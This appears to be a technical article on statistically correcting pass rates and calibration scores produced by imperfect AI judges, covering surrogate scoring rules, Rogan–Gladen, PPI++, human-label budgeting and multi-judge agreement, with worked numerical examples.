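Some rearrangement shows how the surrogate score relates to the correction of an average. For either judge label z, the two formulas combine into one:

R(z) = S(0) + [(z − e0) / J] × [S(1) − S(0)]

The surrogate score replaces the unknown true label y with a corrected judge label, (z − e0)/J. With y in its place, the same formula would give the ordinary score, S(0) for a fail and S(1) for a pass. For the lenient judge, a pass counts as 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a fail as −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Both values lie outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to 1 on outputs that deserve a pass and to 0 on outputs that don't.

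Now suppose that there is no forecast and the evaluator only wants to count passes. The score is then the true label itself, S(y) = y, so S(1) = 1 and S(0) = 0. The surrogate score becomes

R(z) = (z − e0) / J

The average of z over the test set is the raw score p, so the average surrogate score is

(p − e0) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example with 640 passes among 1,000 test items, each pass scores 1.167 and each fail scores −0.5. The total is about 567, so the average is 0.567, the same corrected pass rate as before.

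The proof of unbiasedness doesn't require a proper scoring rule. It works for any quantity that depends on the true label, including the loss from a wrong decision and S(y) = y, which isn't proper because it ignores the forecast. The estimator that Lee and colleagues recommend for average scores is therefore the simplest in a larger class of estimators, and the noise from dividing by J affects the others too.

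### Origins in learning from noisy labels

Liu and Chen adapted the formula from research on training classifiers. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) covers training data in which some labels are wrong and the chance of an error depends on the true class. Training normally selects the classifier with the lowest average loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. With noisy labels, training can select the wrong classifier, for the same reason that judge labels can favour the wrong forecast.

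Natarajan and colleagues replaced the loss with a modified one that has the same expected value as the true loss. Their formula is the one above, with losses in place of scores. They proved that a classifier trained this way approaches the best one available as the amount of training data grows, although the guarantee weakens as J gets smaller. On one synthetic dataset, their methods classified over 88% of examples correctly even though 40% of the training labels were wrong.

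Natarajan and colleagues flipped those labels at random, at rates they chose, so the errors were unrelated to anything else about an example. An AI judge's errors may depend on other features of the example. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold for AI judges.

Liu, Wang and Chen also extended the proof. The original lemma requires e1 + e0 to be below 1, so that J is positive, but the algebra works for any nonzero J.

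### How much noise the correction adds

For a fixed forecast, Liu, Wang and Chen give the variance of the surrogate score as

[p(1 − p) / J²] × [S(1) − S(0)]²

where p is the chance that the judge passes the output. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.8 for every output and half of them deserve a pass. With true labels, the standard deviation of the Brier score is 0.30. With the lenient judge and the surrogate formula it is 0.49, so the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many outputs for the same precision. If both of the judge's error rates were 0.4, making J equal to 0.2, the standard deviation would be 1.5 and the evaluator would need 25 times as many.

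The added noise can be relatively larger for good forecasters. A forecaster who always knows the true label has a Brier score of 1 on every output. With the lenient judge, the same forecaster's surrogate scores range from −0.5 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.65.

The Brier score is a safer choice with a noisy judge than the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule. A forecast's surrogate score differs between a judge pass and a judge fail, and this gap equals the gap between the true scores for the two outcomes divided by J. The gap between Brier scores is at most 1, so the surrogate gap for the lenient judge is at most 1.67. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its surrogate gap for the same judge is 7.7 for a forecast of 0.99 and grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1, so one mistake by the judge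 about a very confident forecast could outweigh dozens of ordinary scores.

These variances assume that the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. If the evaluator estimated them from the earlier calibration set of 200 items, the standard error for 1,000 forecasts of 0.8 would be about 0.03 instead of 0.015.

An error in the measured rates also changes which forecast has the highest expected score. If the evaluator puts e0 at 0.333 when it is really 0.3, a reviewer who believes 0.2 does best by reporting about 0.15. With uncorrected labels, the best report would be 0.42, which is much further from 0.2. Liu, Wang and Chen prove that if each measured rate is within ε of the true one, and ε is no more than a quarter of J, then no surrogate score is off by more than 12ε/J² for a rule with a maximum score of 1. In this example, the limit is 1.1, but the surrogate scores for a forecast of 0.8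 change by at most 0.05. The limit is mainly useful for showing that small measurement errors become dangerous as J approaches zero.

### Scoring a model's stated confidence

Evaluators can use the method to test how well a language model predicts whether its own answers are correct. The model answers questions and gives a probability that each answer is correct. An AI judge then labels each answer as correct or incorrect, and the evaluator uses the judge's error rates on that model's answers to compute an average surrogate Brier score.

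Without the correction, a lenient judge can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gets 20% of a set of hard questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 42%. The judge passes 42% of the answers, so the model appears perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. On easy questions, a model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence would look overconfident, because the same judge passes only 87% of its answers. Training a model on these scores would reward it for predicting the judge's verdict instead of the truth.

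Many researchers use a different measure, AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens to AUROC when an imperfect grader decides which answers are correct. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence scores once the truth is fixed, their result simplifies to

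measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of the grader's passes that are truly correct and b is the share of its fails that are truly incorrect. For the lenient judge and a model that is right half the time, a is 0.75 and b is 0.875, so the last factor is 0.625. True AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become about 0.69 and 0.63. The gap shrinks, but the better method still comes first. AUROC has this protection because it uses only the order of the confidence scores. For the same reason, it can't detect a model whose confidence is uniformly too high.

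Surrogate scoring rules can also score human reviewers' forecasts. A company might ask several reviewers for the probability that each output breaks a policy, and use an AI judge's label as the reference. It could then use surrogate scores to estimate which reviewers forecast most accurately, without a true label for every output. The reviewers would have to make their forecasts before seeing the judge's label, because otherwise they could copy it.

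### When the judge's errors are related to the forecast

The proof assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on the forecast. Formally, the judge's label and the forecast must be conditionally independent given the true label. For example, the judge must pass wrong answers at the same rate whether the model's confidence in them was high or low.

A judge related to the scored model can easily break this condition. If both have learned the same misconception, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the judge passes it. If they also share the knowledge that exposes another mistake, the model is unsure of that answer and the judge fails it. The judge's errors then make the model's confidence look justified.

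Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to half of its wrong answers and 0.2 to the other half. Its true average Brier score on those answers is 0.66. A related judge passes 50% of the high-confidence wrong answers and 10% of the low-confidence ones, so its overall false-pass rate is still 0.3 and it would look normal on an ordinary calibration set. With the lenient judge's overall error rates in the formula, the average surrogate score on these wrong answers is 0.86, which is 0.20 too high. The uncorrected Brier score from the judge's labels would be 0.78. The correction makes the result worse in this case because dividing by J also magnifies the effect of the shared errors.

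Santilli and colleagues raise this concern about using one model both as the judge and as part of the method that measures confidence, although they expect the effect to be limited where judge errors are rare. Their experiments show that answer length can cause the same problem. They tested eight ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on four question-answering datasets and four models, and graded the answers in seven ways. One common measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer, which tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Some graders that count shared words also penalise long answers. When a study combines the two, long answers receive both low confidence and low grades, so the confidence measure looks better than it is. Answer length alone did well as a measure of uncertainty under such graders but came last under AI judges.

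Santilli and colleagues also compared the graders with human labels on 450 answers and found that AI judges agreed most closely with people. They therefore recommend AI judges for this purpose, after checking them against human labels on each new task. The answers tested were short and factual, and had a reference answer, which makes judging relatively easy.

Language could be another link, besides shared model family and length. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages and did especially badly in languages with little training data. If a model is also less confident in those languages, the judge will make more errors where the model's confidence is low.

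An evaluator can test for this dependence by measuring e1 and e0 separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers in the calibration set. With 45 wrong answers in each group, the test would clearly show a difference between false-pass rates of 50% and 10%, but not between rates of 35% and 25%. In the example above, that smaller difference would still inflate the score on wrong answers by 0.05.

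If the judge's error rates differ across confidence bands, the evaluator can correct each band separately, as with answer length. Using a judge from an unrelated model family may reduce the problem, and removing the stated confidence from the judge's prompt removes one direct way it could affect the verdict. If the evaluator needs only the average Brier score and has true labels for a random sample of the same outputs, PPI can correct that average without assuming independence.

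Liu, Wang and Chen argue that their approach can still work for subjective questions, such as whether an essay is well written, but only if the essay's underlying quality is the sole reason that different assessments agree. If a reviewer and an AI judge both like bullet points, a surrogate score will partly reward the reviewer for sharing that taste.

### Forecasting which studies will replicate

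The best-documented practical use of surrogate scoring is in research on replication, which means repeating a published study with new data to see whether the result holds. In 2019, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called SCORE to rate the credibility of claims from about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes how one team asked people to forecast whether each of more than 6,000 claims would replicate.

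SCORE planned only about 250 replications, and their results would take a year or more. In earlier projects, people had traded contracts that paid out according to replication results, and the market prices correctly predicted 73% of 104 outcomes. But contracts on a claim that nobody tests never pay out, so traders have little reason to think carefully about it. The team still ran markets, and it added surveys in which participants estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. It scored the survey answers with the surrogate formula and the Brier score.

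The team had no outside judge with known error rates, so it built a noisy label and estimated the error rates from the participants' own forecasts, which requires further assumptions about how forecasters agree. This let the team award prizes every month, long before any replication finished. Each month had 30 batches of claims, and the participants with the highest surrogate scores in each batch won a prize.

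Liu, Gordon and colleagues report that participation rose after the prizes began, though they had no comparison group without prizes. Market prices also correlated strongly with survey averages that gave more weight to participants with high surrogate scores. The correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, as they acknowledge, because no true outcomes were available. The surveys and markets drew on the same pool of participants, who could have made the same mistakes in both. The first round of markets also averaged fewer than six trades per claim.

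The prizes also changed the incentives. With a strictly proper score, participants expect the highest reward when they report what they believe, provided the reward rises in proportion to the score. If only the top scorers in a batch win, a participant may do better with extreme forecasts, which lower the expected score but raise the chance of a very high one. The first round had 300 claims, or about ten per batch, so luck would have strongly influenced who won even if the forecasts had been scored against true labels.

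Surrogate scores can also help combine forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters before any outcomes were known and combined only the predictions of the top 10%, or of the top ten if that was more. This was more accurate than standard ways of combining everyone's predictions. However, four other scores that need no true outcomes worked about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for selecting forecasters this way than for the surrogate formula itself.

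## Collecting human labels to measure the judge

Every correction described so far depends on a human-labelled calibration set. An evaluator has to decide who labels the outputs, which outputs they label, how many, and when to collect new labels. Labels cost money, so the evaluator also has to decide whether a judge is worth using at all, since people could grade a random sample of the outputs instead.

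### Whom to ask

A correction can only recover the pass rate the chosen labellers would have given. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) treats poorly instructed crowdworkers as another biased judge, whose labels need correcting against better ones.

Some evaluators use a model to produce some of the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. If the judge and the labelling model make the same mistake, the calibration set records it as a correct verdict, and no later correction can detect it.

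Experts have a different drawback. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. The organisation running the benchmark also loses access to its original experts over time, which makes it hard to add newer models. Having new experts relabel some of the old outputs would show how much their standard differs from the first group's.

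### Random samples and quotas

PPI and PPI++ need human labels on a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Chen and colleagues state that whether an output receives a human label must not depend on its true label or its judge label. An evaluator breaks this condition by sending people only the outputs that users complained about, or only those the judge marked as failing.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the two error rates, so the evaluator can set separate quotas for outputs that deserve a pass and outputs that deserve a fail. The difficulty is that nobody knows which group an output belongs to until someone has labelled it. There are three ways to fill the quotas:

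- **Label random outputs until both quotas are full.** This is simple but slow when one group is rare. If 90% of outputs deserve a pass, finding 100 that deserve a fail takes about 1,000 labels. Collot and colleagues point out that discarding the surplus to balance the set wastes expensive labels. The surplus passes can stay in, because they make the estimate of e1 more precise without affecting e0.
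- **Use the judge's verdicts to search, then reweight.** Outputs that the judge failed are more likely to deserve a fail, so labelling extra ones fills that quota faster. The raw counts then give the wrong error rates.
- **Create outputs whose labels are known in advance**, for example by inserting errors into correct answers. This needs little labelling, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes that models really make.

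The second method goes wrong if the evaluator forgets the weights. In the earlier example, the lenient judge (e1 = 0.1, e0 = 0.3) passed 63% of outputs and failed 37%. Suppose people label 100 of its passes and 100 of its fails. On average, 21.4 of the passes and 85.1 of the fails deserve a fail, which suggests a false-pass rate of 21.4/106.5 = 0.20. Weighting the two groups by their real shares restores the right answer:

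e0 = (0.63 × 0.214) / (0.63 × 0.214 + 0.37 × 0.851) = 0.30

Searching this way is also of limited use for finding what the judge missed. In the policy-violation case from Collot and colleagues, 41% of the responses the judge flagged were real violations, compared with 4% of those it didn't flag. Labelling flagged responses finds violations quickly, but the missed ones are all among the unflagged responses, and people have to read about 25 of those to find each violation.

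Collot and colleagues add that a calibration set should contain outputs from several models, because a judge's errors can differ between them.

### How many labels

In one example of the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration labels give a 95% interval narrower than 0.1, assuming the lenient judge, a raw score of 0.3 and unlimited test items. This example is unusually favourable because the raw score equals the judge's false-pass rate, so the corrected score is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Their formula gives a width of 0.13 for 200 labels in total and just under 0.1 for 200 labels of each type, so they may mean 200 of each type.

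Scores in the middle of the range need more human labels. If the true pass rate is 0.55 and judge labels are unlimited, an interval of ±5 points takes about 615 human labels with Rogan–Gladen and about 235 with PPI++. Using human labels alone would take about 380. With any of these methods, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many human labels.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between m0 outputs that deserve a fail and m1 that deserve a pass:

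m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(e0 / e1)

The evaluator should collect more labels for the type of output that is more common in the test set and on which the judge errs more. Since e0 and e1 are unknown, the evaluator first labels a small pilot set, such as ten outputs of each type, to estimate them, and then divides the remaining labels. With the lenient judge and a raw score of 0.85, the rule assigns 47 of 200 labels to fails and 153 to passes. The interval is then about 17% shorter than with an equal split, according to the variance formula.

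However, a random sample can do as well. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges. For a large calibration set, the exact best ratio is

m0 / m1 = [(1 − θ) / θ] × √[e0(1 − e0) / (e1(1 − e1))]

The first factor is the ratio a random sample of the test outputs has on average. If the two error rates are equal, the second factor is 1 and a random sample is the best choice. In the example with a raw score of 0.85, a random sample would contain about 17 fails and 183 passes and give a slightly shorter interval than the rule does.

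Quotas are more useful for measuring the judge itself. If 90% of outputs deserve a pass, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 that deserve a fail, and the standard error of J for the lenient judge is 0.105. A quota of 100 of each type reduces it to 0.055. Having enough of both types also helps an evaluator who plans to reuse the error rates on systems with different pass rates.

### When to label again

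An evaluator who changes the judge or the judging prompt can reuse the existing human labels by running the new version on the calibration set and recalculating the error rates. Fiedler notes that this is already standard advice to practitioners. Evaluating a new system or a new kind of task requires fresh labels, because the error rates may have changed.

A small check on fresh outputs detects only large changes. If the lenient judge's false-pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, an evaluator needs about 40 outputs that deserve a fail in each of the old and new sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 0.4, each set needs about 350 such outputs. An evaluator who finds no significant difference with 50 new labels should therefore not conclude that the old rates still hold. Using PPI++ with a new random sample for each evaluation avoids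 relying on the old rates, but every evaluation then needs new labels.

### Choosing a measure of judge quality

When passes are common, percent agreement can be high even for a judge that almost never fails anything. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend J, or an equivalent measure called balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − e1) + (1 − e0)] / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad ones, so the share of good outputs doesn't affect it. A useless judge scores 0.5. The lenient judge scores 0.8 whether the calibration set contains 10% or 90% good outputs.

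Other common measures do depend on the mix. F1 combines the share of true cases that the judge flags with the share of flagged cases that are true. It ignores the cases that the judge correctly leaves unflagged, and it changes if the evaluator swaps the names of the two labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well.

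Collot and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of choosing one of three judges to rank five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best ranker 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% when choosing by F1 averaged over both labels, 67.5% by agreement and 61.7% by ordinary F1. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so many judges were worse than chance. The size of the advantage may differ for real judges, which are usually more alike. The simulation also gave each judge the same error rates on all five models.

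For a single corrected score, the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the true ones matters more than J, because it determines the precision of PPI++. The two measures can rank judges differently. In another of their cases, 20% of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge caught 50 of the 200 violations and wrongly flagged 20 harmless responses. The other caught 40 and flagged no harmless ones. The first has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.200, but the second has the higher ρ², 0.17 against 0.12, and would save more labels.

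Whichever measure the evaluator uses needs a confidence interval. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's J on answers from one model was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data couldn't rule out that its verdicts were uninformative.

Choosing the best of several judges also uses up labels. If ten judges all have a true J of 0.6 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.055, the highest estimate will be about 0.68 on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore divides the labelled examples into separate blocks for proposing candidates, fitting the correction and choosing among the results. Its experiments keep another block for checking the final choice. Dividing 200 labels this way leaves few for each purpose, which is a reason to consider only a few judges.

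### Human error

Small human error rates can badly distort a judge's measured error rates when one label is rare. Suppose 90% of outputs deserve a pass, and careless labellers mislabel 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 outputs, they wrongly fail 45 good ones and correctly fail 95 bad ones, so nearly a third of the outputs labelled "fail" are good. The lenient judge passes most of those good outputs, which makes its false-pass rate appear to be 0.49 instead of 0.30.

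The labellers' error also biases the corrected pass rate. It comes out at 0.86, the share that the labellers would pass, instead of 0.90. A larger test set or calibration set would not change this.

Checking every label in the rarer group a second time removes much of the problem at little cost, since it covers only 140 of the 1,000 outputs here. Reviewing only the cases where the judge and the labeller disagree is cheaper, but it makes the judge look better than it is, because it corrects human mistakes that count against the judge and leaves those that the judge shares.

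### When experts disagree

Some disagreement remains however careful the labellers are, because the question has no single right answer. The evaluator then has to choose what the pass rate means. Suppose 90% of qualified reviewers would pass each output in one half of a test set, and 40% would pass each output in the other half. There are at least three possible pass rates:

| How the evaluator sets the true label | Pass rate |
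|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reviewer per output | 65% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 66% |
| Majority of all qualified reviewers | 50% |

A correction can recover any of these, depending on the labels in the calibration set. The first is the average share of reviewers who approve, and the last is the share of outputs that most reviewers approve. A panel of three measures neither exactly, because a small panel often passes an output that only 40% of reviewers would approve.

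Labelling more outputs gives a better estimate of the average approval rate than labelling the same ones repeatedly. In this example, one label on each of 200 outputs gives a standard error of 0.034, while three labels on each of 67 outputs give 0.042. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result for comparisons between two answers: when the budget is large enough, labelling new items can be better than repeating labels. But repeated labels are necessary for measuring how much people disagree and for finding the majority verdict.

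Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from the form of the question. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one. Their model separates three sources of variation: differences in how raters interpret the item, careless errors, and differences in how raters choose between answers that seem equally reasonable.

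The third source can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 50% would accept either. If the raters who would accept either choose "not toxic", 20% of the human labels are "toxic". A judge that reads the comment the same way but chooses "toxic" when it would accept either would give that label 70% of the time. Standard validation would record a large error, although the judge and the raters agree about which answers are reasonable.

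In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The evaluator then sets a threshold, such as counting a comment as toxic if at least half the raters include "toxic" in their set. The experiments in the paper's final version covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by validation against forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This figure measures performance against the response-set standard, so it matters most to an evaluator who accepts that standard.

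The researchers say that their findings call the reliability of PPI into question. PPI still gives an unbiased estimate of how often people choose "toxic" when forced to choose, but this rate may not be what the evaluator wants to know. Thresholded response sets could serve as the true label in any of the corrections, but they require several raters per output.

### Whether the judge saves labels

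An evaluator with m human labels can either average them and ignore the judge, or use them to correct the judge's score. The two options are easiest to compare when half the outputs should pass, the judge's two error rates both equal e, and judge labels are unlimited.

Human labels alone have a variance of 0.25/m. For Rogan–Gladen, the error in the raw score disappears, and the errors in the two measured rates remain. With m/2 calibration items of each type, the variance is

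[0.25 × e(1 − e)/(m/2) + 0.25 × e(1 − e)/(m/2)] / J² = e(1 − e) / (mJ²)

Since J = 1 − 2e, the product e(1 − e) equals (1 − J²)/4. Substituting this gives

Rogan–Gladen variance = (0.25/m) × (1 − J²)/J²

This is smaller than the human-only variance only if 1 − J² is less than J², so J must exceed √0.5 ≈ 0.707. Since the judge's accuracy is (1 + J)/2, the judge has to be right more than 85.4% of the time.

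PPI++ has no such threshold. With unlimited judge labels, it multiplies the human-only variance by 1 − ρ². In this symmetrical case ρ equals J, so the factor is 1 − J². The table shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 human labels without a judge:

| Judge's accuracy | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 2,400 | 96 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 525 | 84 |
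| 80% | 0.60 | 178 | 64 |
| 85.4% | 0.71 | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 56 | 36 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 23 | 19 |

A judge that is right 80% of the time saves only about a third of the labels under PPI++ and none under Rogan–Gladen. The savings become large only when the judge is nearly always right.

The two columns are connected because Rogan–Gladen breaks even at exactly the accuracy where PPI++ halves the number of labels. With unlimited judge labels and a large random calibration set, this holds for any pass rate and any pair of error rates. Rogan–Gladen then multiplies the human-only variance by (1 − ρ²)/ρ², which equals 1 at ρ² = 0.5, and PPI++ halves the number of labels at the same ρ².

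### The limit for frontier models

Dorner and colleagues prove that this threshold cannot be reached in an important case. They first show that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ when the true and judge labels are binary, people label a random sample, and the method has no other information about the individual items. The judge can therefore multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

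Second, they show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it grades. In that case, however many outputs the judge grades, using it helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of the answers correctly, so it makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Even then, half its rejections are mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the mistakes are split evenly between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25.

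High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that ignored the answers and passed a random 90% of them would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no bias on this model, but it would save nothing.

The second step depends on the assumption that judging is about as hard as doing the task. This is plausible when the judge has to solve a problem in order to grade it, and a newly released model may well be better at solving it than any available judge. Better judges help only if they improve faster than the models they grade. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, it can multiply the value of each label by at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore multiply that value by up to four.

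Their experiments agree with the theory. They used the judge's answers in place of the answer key on MMLU, and GPT-4's votes in place of the experts' on MT-Bench. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two on both benchmarks, and often well below it on MMLU, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a pass or fail helped slightly. With Llama 3.1-405B as the judge, the gain was below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and just above two for Llama 3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

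None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone, so PPI++ couldn't have doubled the value of the labels with any of them. With GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, PPI++ could have doubled it for some pass rates.

Evaluators can still save more human labels in several cases that the theorem doesn't cover. Judging can be easier than doing the task, for example when the judge only has to match answers to a reference, although someone has to write the reference first. A developer can train a specialised judge if enough labelled data exist. Many evaluations also test cheaper, weaker models that a strong judge can grade reliably. Finally, the theorem assumes that people label a uniform random sample, but an evaluator can choose the sample more carefully.

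### Spending the budget where the judge is unsure

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, let the chance of a human label vary between outputs. The judge grades everything, and output x goes to a person with probability π(x). When a person does label it, the correction counts 1/π(x) times:

contribution of one output = z + (y − z)/π(x) if a person labels it, and z if not

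An output with a 10% chance of getting a human label counts ten times when it is chosen, for itself and for nine similar outputs that weren't chosen. The average of the contributions is unbiased whatever the probabilities are, as long as none is zero and the evaluator records them.

The simplest policy uses the same probability for every output. If a judge label costs c times as much as a human one, the cheapest probability is

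π = √[c × E(y − z)² / (Var(y) − E(y − z)²)]

For pass-or-fail labels, E(y − z)² is the judge's overall error rate. In the example with 200 calibration items, it is 0.19, and the variance of the true labels is 0.2475. If a judge label costs 1% as much as a human label, people should label about 18% of the outputs, which makes the evaluation about 15% cheaper than using human labels alone for the same precision. If the judge's error rate is nearly as large as the variance of the true labels, it is best to have people label everything.

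The active policy sends more of the difficult outputs to people. The best probability of sending an output to a person is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose half the outputs are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong on 4% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. The policy then sends hard outputs to people three times as often as easy ones, since √0.36 is three times √0.04. For the same number of human labels, this cuts the variance due to the judge's errors by 20% compared with labeling both types at the same rate.

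On Chatbot Arena, the researchers estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. This saving is larger than the factor of two, but the conditions were favourable. The expensive labels were majority votes from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human verdicts, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict them. The researchers also used existing labels on other pairs of models to choose the policy's settings.

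Without such data, an evaluator has to label an initial batch to find the settings. The researchers used 200 labels for this, and the gains were smaller. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the active policy was only slightly better than a fixed probability, because the judge's confidence did not predict its errors well. The fixed probability improved on expensive labels alone in all these tests, so it is the safer default for an evaluator who hasn't checked the judge's confidence.

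Other work selects items for different purposes. *Metric Match* (2026) uses the scores of several judges to choose texts for human labelling, to estimate accurately how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives which pairs of answers to label for a ranking when some comparisons cost more than others. Neither method produces a simple random sample, so an evaluator who also wants a corrected average needs to know each item's chance of selection.

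## Using several judges and estimating their errors from agreement

If several judges grade the same outputs, an evaluator can try to infer their error rates from how often they agree, using few or no human labels. This works if the judges' errors are independent given the true label. But AI judges often make the same mistakes, and the method then overestimates their accuracy.

### Error rates from agreement alone

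Suppose three judges grade every output, each with the lenient judge's error rates (e1 = 0.1, e0 = 0.3), and 60% of the outputs deserve a pass. A single judge passes this share of them:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

If the judges err independently, two of them both pass a good output with probability 0.9² and a bad one with probability 0.3². They agree on a pass for

0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.522

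of the outputs, and all three agree on a pass for

0.6 × 0.729 + 0.4 × 0.027 = 0.4482

An evaluator with no true labels can observe the three totals but not the true pass rate or the two error rates that produce them. Liu and Chen need the error rates for their surrogate score formula, so they treat the totals as three equations in these three unknowns.

If the judges' labels were unrelated to the truth, two judges would both pass 0.66² = 0.4356 of the outputs. They actually both pass 0.522. Under the independence assumption, the excess of 0.0864 arises only because both judges' labels track the true label. The excess equals θ(1 − θ)J², which depends on both the true pass rate θ and the judges' quality J, so it can't determine either one alone. The rate at which three judges all pass an output provides the missing information.

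Call the three observed rates c1, c2 and c3. The judge's pass rates on good and bad outputs, 1 − e1 and e0, have this sum and product:

sum = (c3 − c1c2) / (c2 − c1²) = 0.10368 / 0.0864 = 1.2

product = (c1c3 − c2²) / (c2 − c1²) = 0.023328 / 0.0864 = 0.27

The two numbers with a sum of 1.2 and a product of 0.27 are 0.9 and 0.3, so e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.3. The true pass rate is then (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.6.

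With 1,000 outputs, the standard error of that pass rate would be about 0.033, the same as with roughly 215 human labels. The method would therefore save a lot of human labeling if its assumption held.

Judges in a real panel have different error rates. Liu and Chen draw judges at random for each comparison and estimate the panel's average rates. The error in these estimates shrinks as the numbers of judges and items grow. They also prove that agreement among four or more judges adds no further information, because the same three unknowns determine it. In the example, all four judges would pass 39.69% of the outputs. An evaluator with a larger panel can use this figure as a partial check, since a different observed rate would show that the statistical model doesn't fit.

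### The mirror image

The algebra gives two pass rates, 0.9 and 0.3, but doesn't determine which one applies to good outputs. The three agreement rates would be the same if only 40% of the outputs deserved a pass and the judges passed 30% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones.

Liu and Chen show that knowing whether more than half of the outputs deserve a pass is enough to choose between the two solutions. This fails if exactly half do, so they suggest adding items with known labels to shift the balance. An evaluator of AI judges could instead assume that the judges are better than chance, or check a few outputs by hand. Liu and Chen don't assume that their participants are better than chance, because their method also has to detect those who deliberately reverse their answers.

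### Tests on human judgements

Liu and Chen tested the equations on seven sets of yes-or-no answers from people. The questions covered US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. True answers were available, so the estimated error rates could be compared with the real ones:

| Dataset | e1, true | e1, estimated | e0, true | e0, estimated | J, true | J, estimated |
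|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals (1a) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| State capitals (1b) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| State capitals (1c) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge (2) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions (3) | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Art prices (4a) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
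| Art prices (4b) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

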